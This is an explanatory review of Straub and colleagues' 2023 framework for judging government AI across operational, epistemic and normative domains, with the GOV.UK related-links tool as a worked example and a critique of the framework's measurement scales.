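# The multidomain relational framework for institutional AI research and adoption (Straub and colleagues, 2023)

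## What problem did the authors set out to solve?

The multidomain relational framework organises the ideas people use to judge artificial intelligence in government. Its three domains are operational (how well a system works), epistemic (what people can know about it) and normative (the values and entitlements of the people it affects). Six researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed it in 2023: Vincent Straub, Deborah Morgan, Youmna Hashem, John Francis, Saba Esnaashari and Jonathan Bright.

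Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2023) set out their framework in a position paper, *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption*. They ran no experiment and gathered no data, so their case rests on argument and on other people's literature reviews. They posted the first version online on 17 March 2023 and a revision on 17 July. Between those dates, they presented an extended abstract under the same title at the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness in Winterthur, Switzerland.

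Straub and colleagues study "institutional AI", which covers both the AI systems that ministries, agencies and other public bodies use and research on the technical, ethical, social, political and legal aspects of using them. Examples of these systems include a program that suggests related links on a government website and a score that judges use to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date.

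Much of the paper is a criticism of two academic conferences, both founded in 2018: the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists attend them to discuss how AI affects people. Most of the paper's evidence comes from these conferences, although neither focuses on public administration.

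In the paper, "concept" and "method" have special meanings. A concept is an abstract idea, such as bias, that offers a point of view on some part of experience and can be operationalised, or turned into something measurable or checkable. A method is the metric, technical standard or governance mechanism that operationalises it. Some methods operationalise a single concept, as the percentage of correct predictions does for accuracy. Others combine several concepts, as in an algorithmic impact assessment, where an agency works out whom a system may affect and how.

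### The relational problem

Officials want new metrics, standards and mechanisms for AI, but the research that should supply them concentrates on a few ideas, above all mathematical definitions of fair outcomes. Straub and colleagues object that researchers in different fields who are supposed to be studying the same thing do not use one another's ideas, though they accept specialisation itself. They attribute this partly to what they call the relational problem.

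Researchers have not agreed on what key terms mean, including "AI" itself. Subfields also use their own vocabularies, so a machine learning researcher and an ethicist can both write about "discrimination" and mean different things. The authors are most troubled that researchers then fail to connect their concepts, especially those that are easy to quantify, such as accuracy, with those that are not, such as autonomy. The quantifiable concepts of the most popular subfields continue to dominate, and an agency that wants to evaluate its system finds tools based on a small part of what matters. At worst, they say, this continues to harm groups that are already disadvantaged.

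Fairness is their main example, and American employment law shows how the problem arises. Regulators there have a rule of thumb that a hiring test deserves scrutiny if one group passes at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women pass, the ratio is 35/50, or 0.70, so the test deserves scrutiny. Computer scientists turned this rule into a formal measure of bias and gave it the legal name "disparate impact". But in law a ratio below 80% is only the start of the inquiry, as Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. The employer may answer that the test is job related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff may then show that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminated less. Two employers with the same ratio can therefore receive different verdicts.

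Even statistical definitions of fairness conflict with each other. ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, had unequal error rates across groups. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the program was fair because it was equally accurate across groups. Selbst and colleagues argue that mathematics alone cannot determine which standard a court should adopt.

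Philosophers start with different questions, such as whether the worst off should have priority, or whether people's welfare matters more than the gap between them. Straub and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, who complain that most technical work on fairness doesn't engage seriously with theories of equality. Straub and colleagues add that researchers "level down" the broad topic of distributive justice into a single metric. Their phrase is a small example of the problem, because in moral philosophy "levelling down" ordinarily means something different, namely making people equal by making the better off worse off.

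### How narrow was the research?

The best count of topics comes from Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*. They labelled the 224 papers in the conference's proceedings from 2018 to 2021 by topic, allowing several labels per paper. Fairness came up in 69% of the papers, and transparency and accountability in 26% each. Most of the fairness papers dealt with unequal outcomes between social groups, and few examined whether a procedure was fair. Work on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards and rarely addressed regulation. Straub and colleagues rely heavily on this study, though their main quotation from it joins two separate passages.

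Laufer and colleagues also emailed 918 people connected with FAccT. Only 60 (6.5%) replied, so their views are weak evidence of what the whole community thought. Respondents asked for more standard terms, which is close to the diagnosis Straub and colleagues made a year later. But when asked how far the conference had exposed its members to ideas from other disciplines, they gave a mean score of 3.95. Laufer and colleagues read this as generally favourable, which is hard to reconcile with severe conceptual isolation.

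For machine learning itself, the paper cites *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021). For that study, half a dozen researchers read over 3,500 sentences from 100 of the most cited papers at two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, and noted every quality that an author presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89% and efficiency in 84%. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, and 98% made no reference to possible negative effects.

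These striking numbers come from a sample of famous papers in general machine learning. If a paper on a faster optimisation algorithm doesn't mention justice, that is some evidence about the culture of the field but very little about how people evaluate a benefits system. None of the reviews that Straub and colleagues draw on sampled research specifically on government AI.

Abeba Birhane led a second review with a different team and a more relevant sample. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) analysed 526 AIES and FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021 and judged that their treatment of marginalised groups "remained shallow". Straub and colleagues repeat that verdict. The research was narrow, but it was already broadening before they proposed the framework. The share of papers that didn't mention an algorithm's unequal effects on different groups fell from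 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021, while the share that substantially engaged with the subject rose from 12% to 37%. Laufer and colleagues also saw legal, social science and ethics work growing at FAccT, which the framework paper acknowledges near its end.

Selbst and colleagues make a conceptual argument, with no sample. Programmers learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore whatever lies outside it. They say this habit produces an "abstraction error" when applied to fairness, because fairness belongs to social and legal systems such as criminal justice, and software is only one part of those systems. Their clearest example is a risk score sold with a guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some limit. The guarantee assumes that judges follow the score. If a judge follows it only some of the time, or departs from it more often for one kind of defendant, the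 guarantee may be worthless even though the mathematics is correct.

More recent reviews suggest that the technical slant has lasted. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, examined 43 AIES and FAccT papers on trustworthiness from 2018 to 2025 and found that they still tended to prioritize technical precision over social and ethical considerations. Because they pooled the years, their overall finding cannot show whether the balance was improving. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), which compares software engineering with the human sciences, also reports 20 humanities articles that criticize AI fairness work for failing to deal with the complexity of social life.

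The largest recent figure on academic silos comes from *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which compared 1,775 AIES and FAccT papers with 1,780 papers on AI safety, the field concerned with risks from the capabilities of AI systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. A language model scored the papers, and it gave the lowest mark for engagement to any paper that never addressed the other field, whether or not the paper had reason to. They also found many shared concerns, including transparency and reproducibility. Separate communities can evidently work on the same concepts for years without citing each other, which is roughly what Straub and colleagues feared, but the figure does not measure the divisions inside AIES and FAccT that Straub and colleagues wrote about.

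### Does terminology explain it?

All of this supports the claim that research concentrated on a few topics and methods, but it does not show that unsettled terminology was the cause. Straub and colleagues cite several other explanations.

The most direct explanation is money. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, argue that technology companies sponsor FAccT, employ many of its organisers and benefit when ethics stays technical. Their main evidence is a 2021 audit of Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Pymetrics funded the university team that did the audit, the team agreed to limit its analysis to criteria that the company supplied, and four of the audit paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees. One case cannot establish what drives a whole conference. For the rest of their argument,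 Young and colleagues rely largely on parallels with tobacco and pharmaceutical research, where there is much more evidence of sponsors' influence.

Concentrated power is a related explanation. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane and colleagues found that the share of top-cited papers with a corporate author rose from 24% in 2008/09 to 55% in 2018/19. They also argue that the field defines its favourite values in ways that suit the powerful. Efficiency, for instance, mostly means the ability to scale up to larger models and datasets, which helps those who already own the computers. (Straub and colleagues credit the point about centralised power to *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, apparently by mistake.)

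Straub and colleagues respond that social factors and economic incentives clearly influence *what* researchers study, whereas their own theory is about *how* researchers study the same topic. This distinction seems too neat, because both rival accounts also address the "how", which Straub and colleagues reserve for terminology. Young and colleagues object to how the Pymetrics audit team studied fairness in hiring, including who paid, who set the scope and which questions fell outside it. Critics of the conference would presumably want it to cover the topic itself. Birhane and colleagues likewise describe how the field defines and measures its values.

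The timing also weakens their case. Research at the two conferences broadened between 2018 and 2021 while scholars were still disputing the definition of fairness, so agreement on terms cannot have been a precondition for wider coverage. Straub and colleagues could fairly answer that covering more topics is not the same as connecting them. But they would then need to count how often papers connect a measurable concept to one that is hard to measure, and check whether this happens more where terms are settled. Nobody in the literature they cite made that count.

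A weaker claim, that separate vocabularies make an existing division worse, has better support. de Troya and colleagues (2025) observe that each discipline has its own language, and argue that passing information between disciplines necessarily removes detail, some of which matters for understanding social problems. This mechanism is plausible and fits what happened to disparate impact when computer scientists took the concept from the courts. But the argument doesn't establish how much of the narrowness this mechanism explains.

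It is also unclear which way the causation runs, since isolated groups tend to develop their own jargon. The versions of the paper differ on this. In the June 2023 abstract, Straub and colleagues define the relational problem as "differing value-based terminologies" together with conceptual isolation between fields, and they give both as reasons why basic questions remain unsettled. In the longer paper, the unsettled questions are themselves the problem, and they contribute to isolation, among other things. The longer paper also drops "value-based" from the definition, which is a pity, because with that phrase Straub and colleagues conceded that people may choose different words because they care about different things. In the conclusion of the longer paper, they do allow that the newness of the field, academic politics and industry influence may be behind the fragmentation. If so, confused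 terminology could be a link in the chain that Young and colleagues describe.

Settled definitions may not be desirable either. Selbst and colleagues hold that fairness is contestable by nature, and that fixing its meaning in code picks a side without an open process. Straub and colleagues seem to take this concern seriously, since they decline to propose definitions. They ask only that researchers relate the terms they already have, which is a more modest remedy than their diagnosis would suggest.

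The July revision adds a section on practical use, built around a recommender system for a government website. This part of the proposal depends much less on the paper's explanation for why researchers neglected some questions. Whatever the reason, a reminder could help an official who has checked a system's accuracy but forgotten to ask whether anyone can explain its outputs.

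## How does the framework work?

Straub and colleagues present the reminder as a chart with one column for each domain and four rows: the domain's name, scope, example concepts and example methods. The table below swaps the chart's rows and columns and adds the research that inspired each domain.

| Domain | Scope | Example concepts | Example methods | Inspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Routine machine activities and technical functionality | Accuracy, efficiency, reliability, robustness | Classification accuracy, performance benchmarks, reporting cards | Social science on how people's behaviour and beliefs affect a system's performance |
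| Epistemic | Knowledge-related issues where people and machines meet | Explainability, interpretability, reproducibility, transparency | Human-in-the-loop, documentation checklists | Computer science on what participants in a system can know |
| Normative | Moral entitlements, principles and values of affected groups | Equality, fairness, priority, welfare | Algorithmic impact assessments, classification parity | Moral philosophy on the political decisions behind AI's social effects |

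The methods include reporting cards, which briefly summarize what a model is for and how well it performs, and documentation checklists, which list the facts developers should record, for instance about their data. "Human-in-the-loop" means a person reviews the system's output before it takes effect. Classification parity means the system performs equally well for different groups by some chosen measure. Straub and colleagues also listed "metrics" in the epistemic column but gave no example.

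### What belongs in each domain

Most operational concepts are easy to turn into numbers, so an official can use them to compare two systems quickly. A companion paper, *Artificial intelligence in government* (Straub, Morgan and colleagues, 2022), traces this domain to research on how bureaucrats' behaviour and beliefs affect performance, so it counts officials' discretion and their willingness to implement a change as operational concepts. In the framework's chart, however, the domain's scope refers only to machines, and all four example concepts describe the software.

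The epistemic domain covers both people's attitudes, such as a citizen's wish for transparency, and features of the software, such as a model's interpretability. The name comes from computer security, where researchers analyse protocols, or fixed exchanges of messages such as a login. They can describe a protocol operationally, by its steps, or epistemically, by what each participant knows. In *Operational and Epistemic Approaches to Protocol Analysis*, Dechesne, Mousavi and Orzan (2007) wrote that the two approaches had developed in parallel, and proposed a framework for modelling steps and reasoning about knowledge together. Straub and colleagues have a similar aim for government AI, but they borrowed only the distinction, and their chart has nothing comparable to the formal logic that Dechesne and colleagues used to connect the two sides.

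Some normative concepts come from practical ethics, such as the duty to do no harm, and others from law, such as human rights. The values that count include those of developers and officials as well as the public. Straub and colleagues want computer scientists as well as ethicists to work on this domain, because principles will affect practice only if computer scientists help operationalise its concepts.

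### Working through the chart

Read from top to bottom, the chart gives an official a procedure:

1. Check that the evaluation covers all three domains.
2. Use each domain's scope to decide which questions belong there.
3. Choose the concepts that matter for this system.
4. Choose methods that suit the setting.

The order matters, because an official who starts with whatever tests are available will end up evaluating only what those tests measure.

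Straub and colleagues also want people to "think horizontally", which means connecting concepts across the columns. A machine learning researcher who works on fairness should ask how it relates to welfare, its neighbour in the normative domain. The researcher should also ask how accurate and efficient the model is, and whether anyone can interpret it or reproduce its results. A scholar of transparency should likewise consider robustness and reliability, because a full explanation of a system is of little use if the system keeps failing. Researchers don't have to cover every concept in every domain.

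In the companion paper, Straub and colleagues give an example of a missing connection. They object that frameworks from the US standards institute NIST and from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, treat whether a model's outputs are explainable as separate from whether its users can understand and contest them. A developer could then pass a test of explainability with an explanation that only another developer can follow.

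### The GOV.UK example

The framework paper's example is the tool that suggests related links on GOV.UK, the British government's website. The Government Digital Service, which runs the site, published enough about the tool to apply every row of the chart to it.

In 2019 the site had over 400,000 pages, and only about 2,000 had related links, all chosen by hand. The Cabinet Office (2022) explains in a transparency record how the tool extended them to nearly the whole site. The software builds a network in which each page is a point. It joins two pages if one links to the other, or if at least five users moved between them in the previous three weeks. An algorithm called node2vec then gives each page a list of numbers that represents its position in the network. The software compares these lists and publishes links on each page to the five most similar ones. It repeats this every three weeks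 without anyone approving the results, and every visitor to a page sees the same links.

The operational domain comes first in the chart, where accuracy is the obvious concept to choose. The developers measured users' behaviour instead, because there is no answer key for whether two pages are "related". In the experiment described in *A or B?* (2019), they randomly sent half of the users to a version of the site with generated links and half to a version without them. With the best algorithms, people clicked a related link in over 2.4% of their journeys. They also used the site's search box less, which the team took as a sign that fewer people were lost. Node2vec reduced journeys that used search by about 25%, and another algorithm by about 35%. The team still chose node2vec because it had more potential for improvement. They also kept the hand-picked links, reasoning that an algorithm lacks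 an expert's grasp of context.

Even a simple measure can be imprecise. In June 2022 the Cabinet Office put the click rate at about 5% of visits to a content page. A month later, the Government Digital Service's *Opening up our code and logic for algorithmic decision-making* (2022) put it at 2% to 3% of visits to a page. Both figures leave out users who refused analytics cookies.

Reliability is a separate operational concept, and an official has to keep checking it. As the volume of content grew, the tool used to run out of memory and crash, until the developers made it more efficient. The Cabinet Office's record, republished in February 2024, still listed the tool as in production. By 12 December 2024, the date on the *govuk-design-guide* file, the site's designers had marked the algorithm as "currently broken". *Related Navigation*, the published version of that guide, also lists whether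 related links are worth keeping as an open question.

For the epistemic domain, the developers had already put their code online, but the Government Digital Service acknowledged that this wasn't enough. Some details about the data and assumptions were missing or inaccessible to non-technical readers. The team therefore answered the questions in a government template about what the tool does, how it works and which alternatives they had considered. They found that writing the answers also helped them clarify their own assumptions. Reproducibility is weaker because the record gives no address for the data, so an outsider can read the code but can't retrain the same model.

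Publishing a record also didn't ensure that users understood the links. In research from November 2021, which the designers summarise in *Related Navigation*, people who advise others had quite different ideas of what "related content" meant. One wondered whether the links were pages that someone had recently clicked on, a reasonable guess given that the model learned from users' movements.

The normative questions are about who might be hurt or poorly served. An insensitive link can distress someone, so the team barred air accident reports from appearing as suggestions. The Government Digital Service's *Training algorithms to create related content links* (2019) explains that they also decided to show no related links on notices of deaths. Fairness got less attention. The template has room for equality impact, but the only impact assessment in the Cabinet Office record covers data protection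 for the site's web analytics in general. The record does not compare how well the links serve different groups.

An invented example shows why that comparison could matter. Suppose that 9,000 people visit on modern devices and 1,000 on old ones, and that the links are useful to 92% of the first group and 60% of the second. The overall score is then 88.8% (8,280 + 600 = 8,880 of 10,000 visitors). The links fail 40% of people with old devices, compared with 8% of the others, so a tenth of the visitors experience more than a third of the failures (400 of 1,120). An official who saw only the overall score would miss this difference and probably be content.

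The overall score could improve while the gap widened. If the developers raised the figure for modern devices to 93% and did nothing for old ones, the total would rise to 89.7%. Someone has to ask the normative question before anyone thinks to split the data. The team would then need to find out why the links fail on old devices, which is an epistemic matter, and officials would have to judge whether the gap is unfair or merely unequal.

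The last row covers methods. For a recommender on a local public website, Straub and colleagues suggest that documentation checklists and reporting cards may be enough for reliability and interpretability. This seems sensible, since a bad link usually wastes only a click. But neither document would show the gap between devices unless it included results by group, so I would add a parity metric even here.

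### The same tool in a hospital

Straub and colleagues then imagine a national healthcare provider using a similar system to recommend medication. The domains and their scopes stay the same, but the concepts differ in importance. Accuracy can no longer be measured by clicks, because a drug that doctors often prescribe may still be wrong for a particular patient. Explainability matters more, since a clinician needs a reason to accept or reject the suggestion. Considering welfare now involves accounting for the possibility of serious injury.

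Straub and colleagues add one method, human-in-the-loop. On GOV.UK, people correct bad links after publication, about two or three times a month according to the Cabinet Office. Correcting a dangerous prescription afterwards would be too late, so a clinician would have to review each recommendation before the patient takes anything. By the same reasoning, the provider would want an impact assessment before launch and a comparison of harmful errors across groups of patients. Both are in the chart's normative column.

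Adding a clinician only helps if the clinician can spot mistakes. Someone with ten seconds and no explanation may approve whatever appears on the screen. The review therefore depends on interpretability, and also on the system's error rate, which the clinician needs in order to judge how much to doubt a recommendation. The two papers classify human review differently: it is epistemic in the chart, but in the companion paper Straub and colleagues group it with oversight, under the normative domain. Both classifications make sense here, because the clinician has to understand the recommendation and the patient has a claim to a considered human decision.

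### Three scales

An official can apply the chart to a single application (the micro scale), a set of similar applications (meso) or all institutional AI (macro). A micro study might look at the GOV.UK tool, a meso study might compare recommenders across public websites, and a macro study might cover every AI system in government.

Different problems appear at each scale. In the invented example, poor links on old devices are a nuisance. If the same people also got worse results from a benefits chatbot and an appointment system, the combined disadvantage could be serious, even if each agency considered its own gap tolerable. The requirements for transparency also change with scale. An agency can explain one tool with one record, but comparing many tools requires agencies to answer the same questions. The Government Digital Service tested a template for this purpose.

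### What the authors leave open

Besides leaving terms undefined, Straub and colleagues decline to rank the concepts or give a complete list. They reason that disciplines rightly value different topics and that a concept's importance depends on the setting. In the companion paper, however, they list 37 core concepts with definitions from the literature, of which 15 are operational, 9 epistemic and 13 normative. Leaving out such a list makes the framework easier to adapt but gives officials no help when concepts conflict. For example, if the more accurate medication system is harder to explain, a hospital can use the chart to see that it should consider both qualities, but not to choose between the systems.

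Straub and colleagues also tried to draw the scopes narrowly enough for each concept to fall into a single domain, but they admit that some complex concepts, such as accountability, can belong to more than one. For the companion paper, they assigned every concept to one domain according to its prevailing use, and put accountability in the normative domain. But the definition they quote covers both being able to determine whether a decision met the relevant standards and being able to hold someone responsible if it didn't. The first part is about knowledge, so it would fit the epistemic domain just as well.

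Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, help to explain the overlap. They define accountability as a relationship in which one party must justify its conduct to another, which can question and judge it. Policymakers use this relationship to pursue compliance with standards, reporting, oversight and enforcement. Reporting is mainly epistemic because it produces the information that the judging party needs, while enforcement is normative because it determines what consequences someone should bear. Compliance can also involve the operational domain, since Novelli and colleagues include efficiency and effectiveness among the standards for public officials.

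The GOV.UK tool does better on reporting than on other parts of accountability. The Cabinet Office names the responsible team and gives a contact address, but it entered "n/a" under "senior responsible owner". Members of the public can report a bad link, and departments can ask for a correction. In *Ask for related links to be updated or removed*, the Government Digital Service promises to review these requests case by case. An official who treated accountability as purely epistemic might be satisfied with the detailed record and miss that no senior person has to answer for the tool. That hardly matters for a list of links, but a patient harmed by a recommended drug would need to know who was responsible.

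## Do the three domains hold up, and can they be measured?

The three domains are older than the framework paper. They go back to the first version of the companion paper, from October 2022, in which Straub and colleagues sorted the 37 core concepts and 70 related terms from the literature on AI in government.

Straub and colleagues took the three domains from a preliminary scan of the literature, then used them both to guide their keyword search and to sort the results. All 107 terms fit, but a search for three themes will mostly find material that fits them. The exercise therefore shows that the domains can accommodate many terms, not that three domains are better than two or five, or that someone else would sort the terms the same way.

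Agreement on which concept belongs in which domain would be easy to measure. Two people who hadn't read the paper could sort the 37 core concepts separately. If they sorted at random but in the paper's proportions (15 operational, 9 epistemic and 13 normative), they would still agree on about 35% of the concepts ((15² + 9² + 13²) / 37²), so their actual agreement would have to be well above that to be meaningful. Straub and colleagues leave open how much agreement researchers need.

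### The network of terms

Straub and colleagues used a different method for the journal version of the companion paper, published in October 2023. They searched Google Scholar for 12 keywords taken from seven highly cited articles. They ran the search on 11 March 2023, six days before the framework paper went online, and updated it in May. They kept the most cited quarter of the first 1,000 results, then removed books and journals in the natural sciences. Adding the original seven articles brought the total to 99.

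Straub and colleagues used a program called YAKE! to pick up to ten single words from each article, based on statistical features of the text. They discarded the words that weren't concepts, read the abstracts for anything the program had missed, and ended up with 69 terms. They then drew a network linking any two terms that appeared in the same article. Five terms had no links. The other 64 had 120 links between them, about 6% of the 2,016 possible (64 × 63 / 2).

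An algorithm then looked for groups of terms with many links inside the group and few to the rest. It found five groups:

| Cluster (authors' label) | Number of terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal and public expectations | 23 | Public, social, discretion, explainability, safety, dignity |
| Ethical implications of intelligence | 22 | Ethical, intelligence, bias, privacy, knowledge |
| Epistemic validation concerns | 10 | Transparency, trust, accountable, normative |
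| No label | 5 | Organizational, operational, performance, capability, sociotechnical |
| No label | 4 | Analytical, awareness, intuitive, intention |

Only the third cluster looks much like one of the domains, and even that one includes "accountable" and "normative". Explainability, a standard example of an epistemic concept, was grouped with public expectations. Fairness and interpretability are in the framework's chart but not in the network, because neither was among the extracted terms. Straub and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say their mapping is not exhaustive.

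I wouldn't read much into the mismatch, because the clusters rest on very little data. Transparency occurs five times in the whole collection and explainability three times, so one or two more articles could have moved either term. The search terms also influenced the result. They included "intelligence", which has 23 links, and "public", which has 22. More than a third of all links involve one of these two words, and the two largest clusters formed around them.

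A more basic reason for caution is that words that often occur together, such as "doctor" and "patient", need not be the same kind of thing. An article on the trade-off between accuracy and fairness would link an operational concept to a normative one, which the framework is meant to encourage. If all researchers did this, the clusters would match the domains less well. A category can be useful because it groups similar questions, whether or not scholars already discuss them together.

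*Semantic Mapping of AI-for-Government Research* (2025) offers a larger map with a similar limitation. It used a language model to turn abstracts into lists of numbers, then linked articles whose lists were very similar. The result was 1,811 linked articles in 108 communities, nine of which had more than 50 articles. Those nine are mostly subject areas, such as healthcare, education and pandemic management, and none corresponds to any of the three domains. The limitation is that the map groups whole articles, and one article about AI in hospitals can deal with accuracy, explanation and fairness at once.

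Straub and colleagues take the shortage of links as a sign that scholars aren't connecting their ideas, which is the relational problem. They may be right, but their method would produce few links even in a well-connected field. An article with two terms contributes one link, while an article with ten contributes 45. The program took at most ten words per article, and Straub and colleagues then discarded most of the candidates. The 87 articles that still had any terms contributed fewer than 1.4 distinct links each on average, which suggests that most had very few terms left. They found no difference in their results when they raised the limit above ten, so the discarding may matter more than the limit.

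Straub and colleagues were surprised to find no link between "trust" and "public". *Semantic Mapping of AI-for-Government Research* identifies a community of 203 articles on citizens' trust in public-sector AI and their acceptance of it. Many are recent, but Aoki's experiment in Japan on trust in chatbots dates from 2020, well before Straub and colleagues ran their search. The link is probably missing because of which articles and words were included in their network.

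Other researchers can rerun the analysis with longer phrases and a looser filter to see how much of the sparseness remains. Ecosyste.ms' *article-ai-gov-framework*, a catalogue entry for the paper's online repository, lists the search results, the code for extracting keywords and the network file.

### The missing organisational domain

Ideas about how an agency works have no fixed place in the scheme. In October 2022, Straub and colleagues classed goal congruence (whether people in the agency are pursuing the same ends), discretion, and willingness to implement a change as operational, but the framework paper's examples include none of the three.

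In the journal version, organisational matters are scattered. The definition of the operational dimension covers standards of organisation, but its scale lists only qualities such as safety and reliability. ISO/IEC 38507, an international standard on how organisations should govern their use of AI, comes under the normative dimension. The network does not settle where organisational matters belong, since "organizational" appears next to "operational" while "discretion" and "bureaucratic" appear among public expectations.

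Other scholars give organisations a category of their own. Madan and Ashok (2023), in *AI adoption and diffusion in public administration*, reviewed 73 publications and sorted the influences on adoption into technology, organisation and environment. They took this scheme from a 1990 book by Tornatzky and Fleischer, who assumed that organisation and environment matter as much as technology. The organisation category includes an agency's resources, its culture and any routines too rigid to change.

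This doesn't prove that the framework needs a fourth domain. Madan and Ashok also chose their categories in advance and coded the publications with a template based on them, so their review is no more independent as a test than the 2022 sorting. They wanted to explain why agencies adopt AI, whereas Straub and colleagues want to evaluate the systems. Rigid routines, for example, may explain why a tool failed without being a fault in the tool.

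An official has to care about both, though. Imagine a council that buys a program to flag urgent housing repairs. The flags are accurate, the staff understand them, and no group of tenants does worse than another. But managers still judge staff on how quickly they clear the oldest requests, so nobody acts on the flags and urgent repairs wait as long as before. The council could fill in all three columns of the framework's chart and miss this problem, because the operational column is about machines.

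The simplest repair would be to widen the operational domain to include staff and their routines. This would restore the scope the authors gave it in 2022 and suit the social science that inspired it. A fourth domain would be harder to overlook, but it would create new boundary disputes. Discretion, for instance, concerns both how an office runs and whether a citizen is entitled to have a person consider the case.

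### From domains to scales

The domains in the framework paper are headings, and nobody can score a system on a heading. In the journal version, Straub and colleagues propose three dimensions that people could in principle measure, each with three levels:

| Dimension | What it covers | Levels | Examples of linked standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational fitness | How far the system meets standards of organisation, construction and functioning, and how far it is likely to outperform other agents at its task | Basic, intermediate, advanced | International standards on classification performance and the robustness of neural networks |
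| Epistemic alignment | How far information about the system meets standards for sharing knowledge, and how far all affected parties know its behaviour in every circumstance | Nominal, dispersed, uniform | UK Algorithmic Transparency Standard, IEEE standard on the transparency of autonomous systems |
| Normative divergence | How far the system's behaviour and its consequences depart from formal institutional standards and from what affected parties find acceptable | Low, moderate, high | New Zealand's algorithm charter, Canada's impact assessment tool, a UK survey of public attitudes |

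"Other agents" can be people or machines. A high level is good on the first two dimensions and bad on the third. Straub and colleagues had earlier called the second dimension "epistemic completeness" and the third "normative salience". Renaming the third dimension changed its meaning, since a welfare system can raise grave moral questions (salience) while staying within every rule and expectation (low divergence).

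The levels put some concepts ahead of others, which the framework paper declines to do. A "basic" system must above all be effective. The intermediate level adds safety, and "advanced" adds reliability, usability and adaptability. On the epistemic scale, transparency comes first, then explainability, then reproducibility, interpretability and openness. The stated reason for this order is that effectiveness and transparency are prerequisites for the rest. That seems right for effectiveness but doubtful for transparency, because an agency could give every applicant clear reasons for a decision and still publish nothing about the system.

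Each definition also has two parts, and the scales don't always cover both. Operational fitness is partly about outperforming others, but its levels mention only benchmarks. Unless those benchmarks are based on human performance, a program could be "advanced" and still do worse than the clerks it replaced. The epistemic levels mix how complete knowledge is with how it is distributed. Knowledge is "incomplete" at the lowest level and unequally distributed at the middle one, though it could easily be both. The top level is more realistic than the definition, since it requires only that each party have the knowledge appropriate to that party.

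The most awkward gap is in the normative scale, which has no level for a system that follows every rule but that nearly everyone finds unacceptable. This situation is fairly common in politics. At the low level, a system complies with formal standards and people find it acceptable. At the moderate level, it complies with the standards but people disagree about it. At the high level, it breaches the standards.

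Straub and colleagues rate several kinds of system on these scales. They rate complex lethal autonomous weapons, such as armed drones that hunt enemy fighters in a city, as advanced in fitness, nominal in epistemic alignment and high in normative divergence. They rate the GOV.UK related-links tool as also advanced in fitness, but dispersed in epistemic alignment and low in normative divergence. Few people would dispute the contrast, but the ratings are illustrations. They are based on surveys of public attitudes to AI where possible and on the researchers' own interpretation elsewhere, and neither system was scored against the linked standards. The published evidence on the GOV.UK tool, mainly clicks and searches, falls well short of showing that it met all the benchmarks, which range from safety to adaptability.

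The scale also has no level for a system that doesn't work, so the GOV.UK links algorithm had no place on it once it broke. Straub and colleagues leave such systems out because they assume governments withdraw them. They cite a study by Redden and colleagues in which half of the decisions to pause or cancel a system involved doubts about its effectiveness. But that study is evidence about why governments withdraw systems, and we can't infer from it how many bad ones they keep, which are the ones an official auditing a department's software would want to find.

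Linked standards could make the ratings less subjective, but they don't yet amount to a measuring instrument. Some test a specific property, such as robustness, while others, especially in the normative domain, are charters, surveys and assessment procedures with no common unit. The list also raises doubts again about the boundaries between domains, because it places an international standard on bias under operational fitness, while fairness belongs to the normative domain. Straub and colleagues also put no numbers on the "critical benchmarks" that define the lower two levels of operational fitness and of epistemic alignment, so two conscientious officials could rate the same system differently. They accept that normative divergence is the hardest dimension to standardise and that measuring it may be impossible in some settings, because norms are local and qualities such as accountability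 may only make sense when applied to people.

### The ten open questions

Straub and colleagues end the framework paper with ten questions for future research. Five are about the domains, and the journal version of the companion paper partly answers a few of the ten.

| Theme | Questions in the framework paper | What the companion paper contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Should the domains become measurable concepts? | A first attempt, in the three dimensions |
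| | How much agreement do researchers need on where a concept belongs? | No answer |
| | Is there value in uniting the domains in a single category? | One chart with three separate axes, and no single score |
| | How can lessons from one domain improve the definitions of others? | No answer |
| | Are there other domains worth adding? | No answer, though organisation is an obvious candidate |
| Weighting | Should some concepts in a domain count for more? | Partly: effectiveness and transparency come first |
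| | How much focus on one domain at the expense of others is acceptable? | No answer |
| Choice of methods | Which methods depend least on the setting? | A hint that technical standards travel better than normative ones |
| | Which method suits a given concept? | Partly: standards for robustness, transparency and explainability |
| Strength of relations | How can researchers measure the links between concepts and methods? | A number for links between concepts, none for methods |

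The unanswered question of how to weight the dimensions matters most in practice. An agency with a highly effective system that many people object to can use the dimensions to describe its situation, but not to weigh a level on one against a level on another. Straub and colleagues ask whether such systems must always remain contested, which more or less leaves the question to other researchers.

Straub and colleagues' measure of the strength of relations is more concrete, but it can exaggerate links between rare terms. They weighted each link in the network by "association strength", which corrects for how common the two terms are. In its usual form, the measure divides the number of times two terms occur together by the product of their separate totals. Two terms that each occur five times, twice together, score 2/25, or 0.08. Two terms that each occur once, in the same article, score 1.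 A single article can therefore create the strongest link in the network, which is a serious weakness when even transparency occurs only five times. The measure also reflects only how often scholars mention two ideas together, so a hospital choosing between two medication systems would still have to test them to learn how much accuracy it would give up for a better explanation.

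## What does the framework offer a government that uses AI today?

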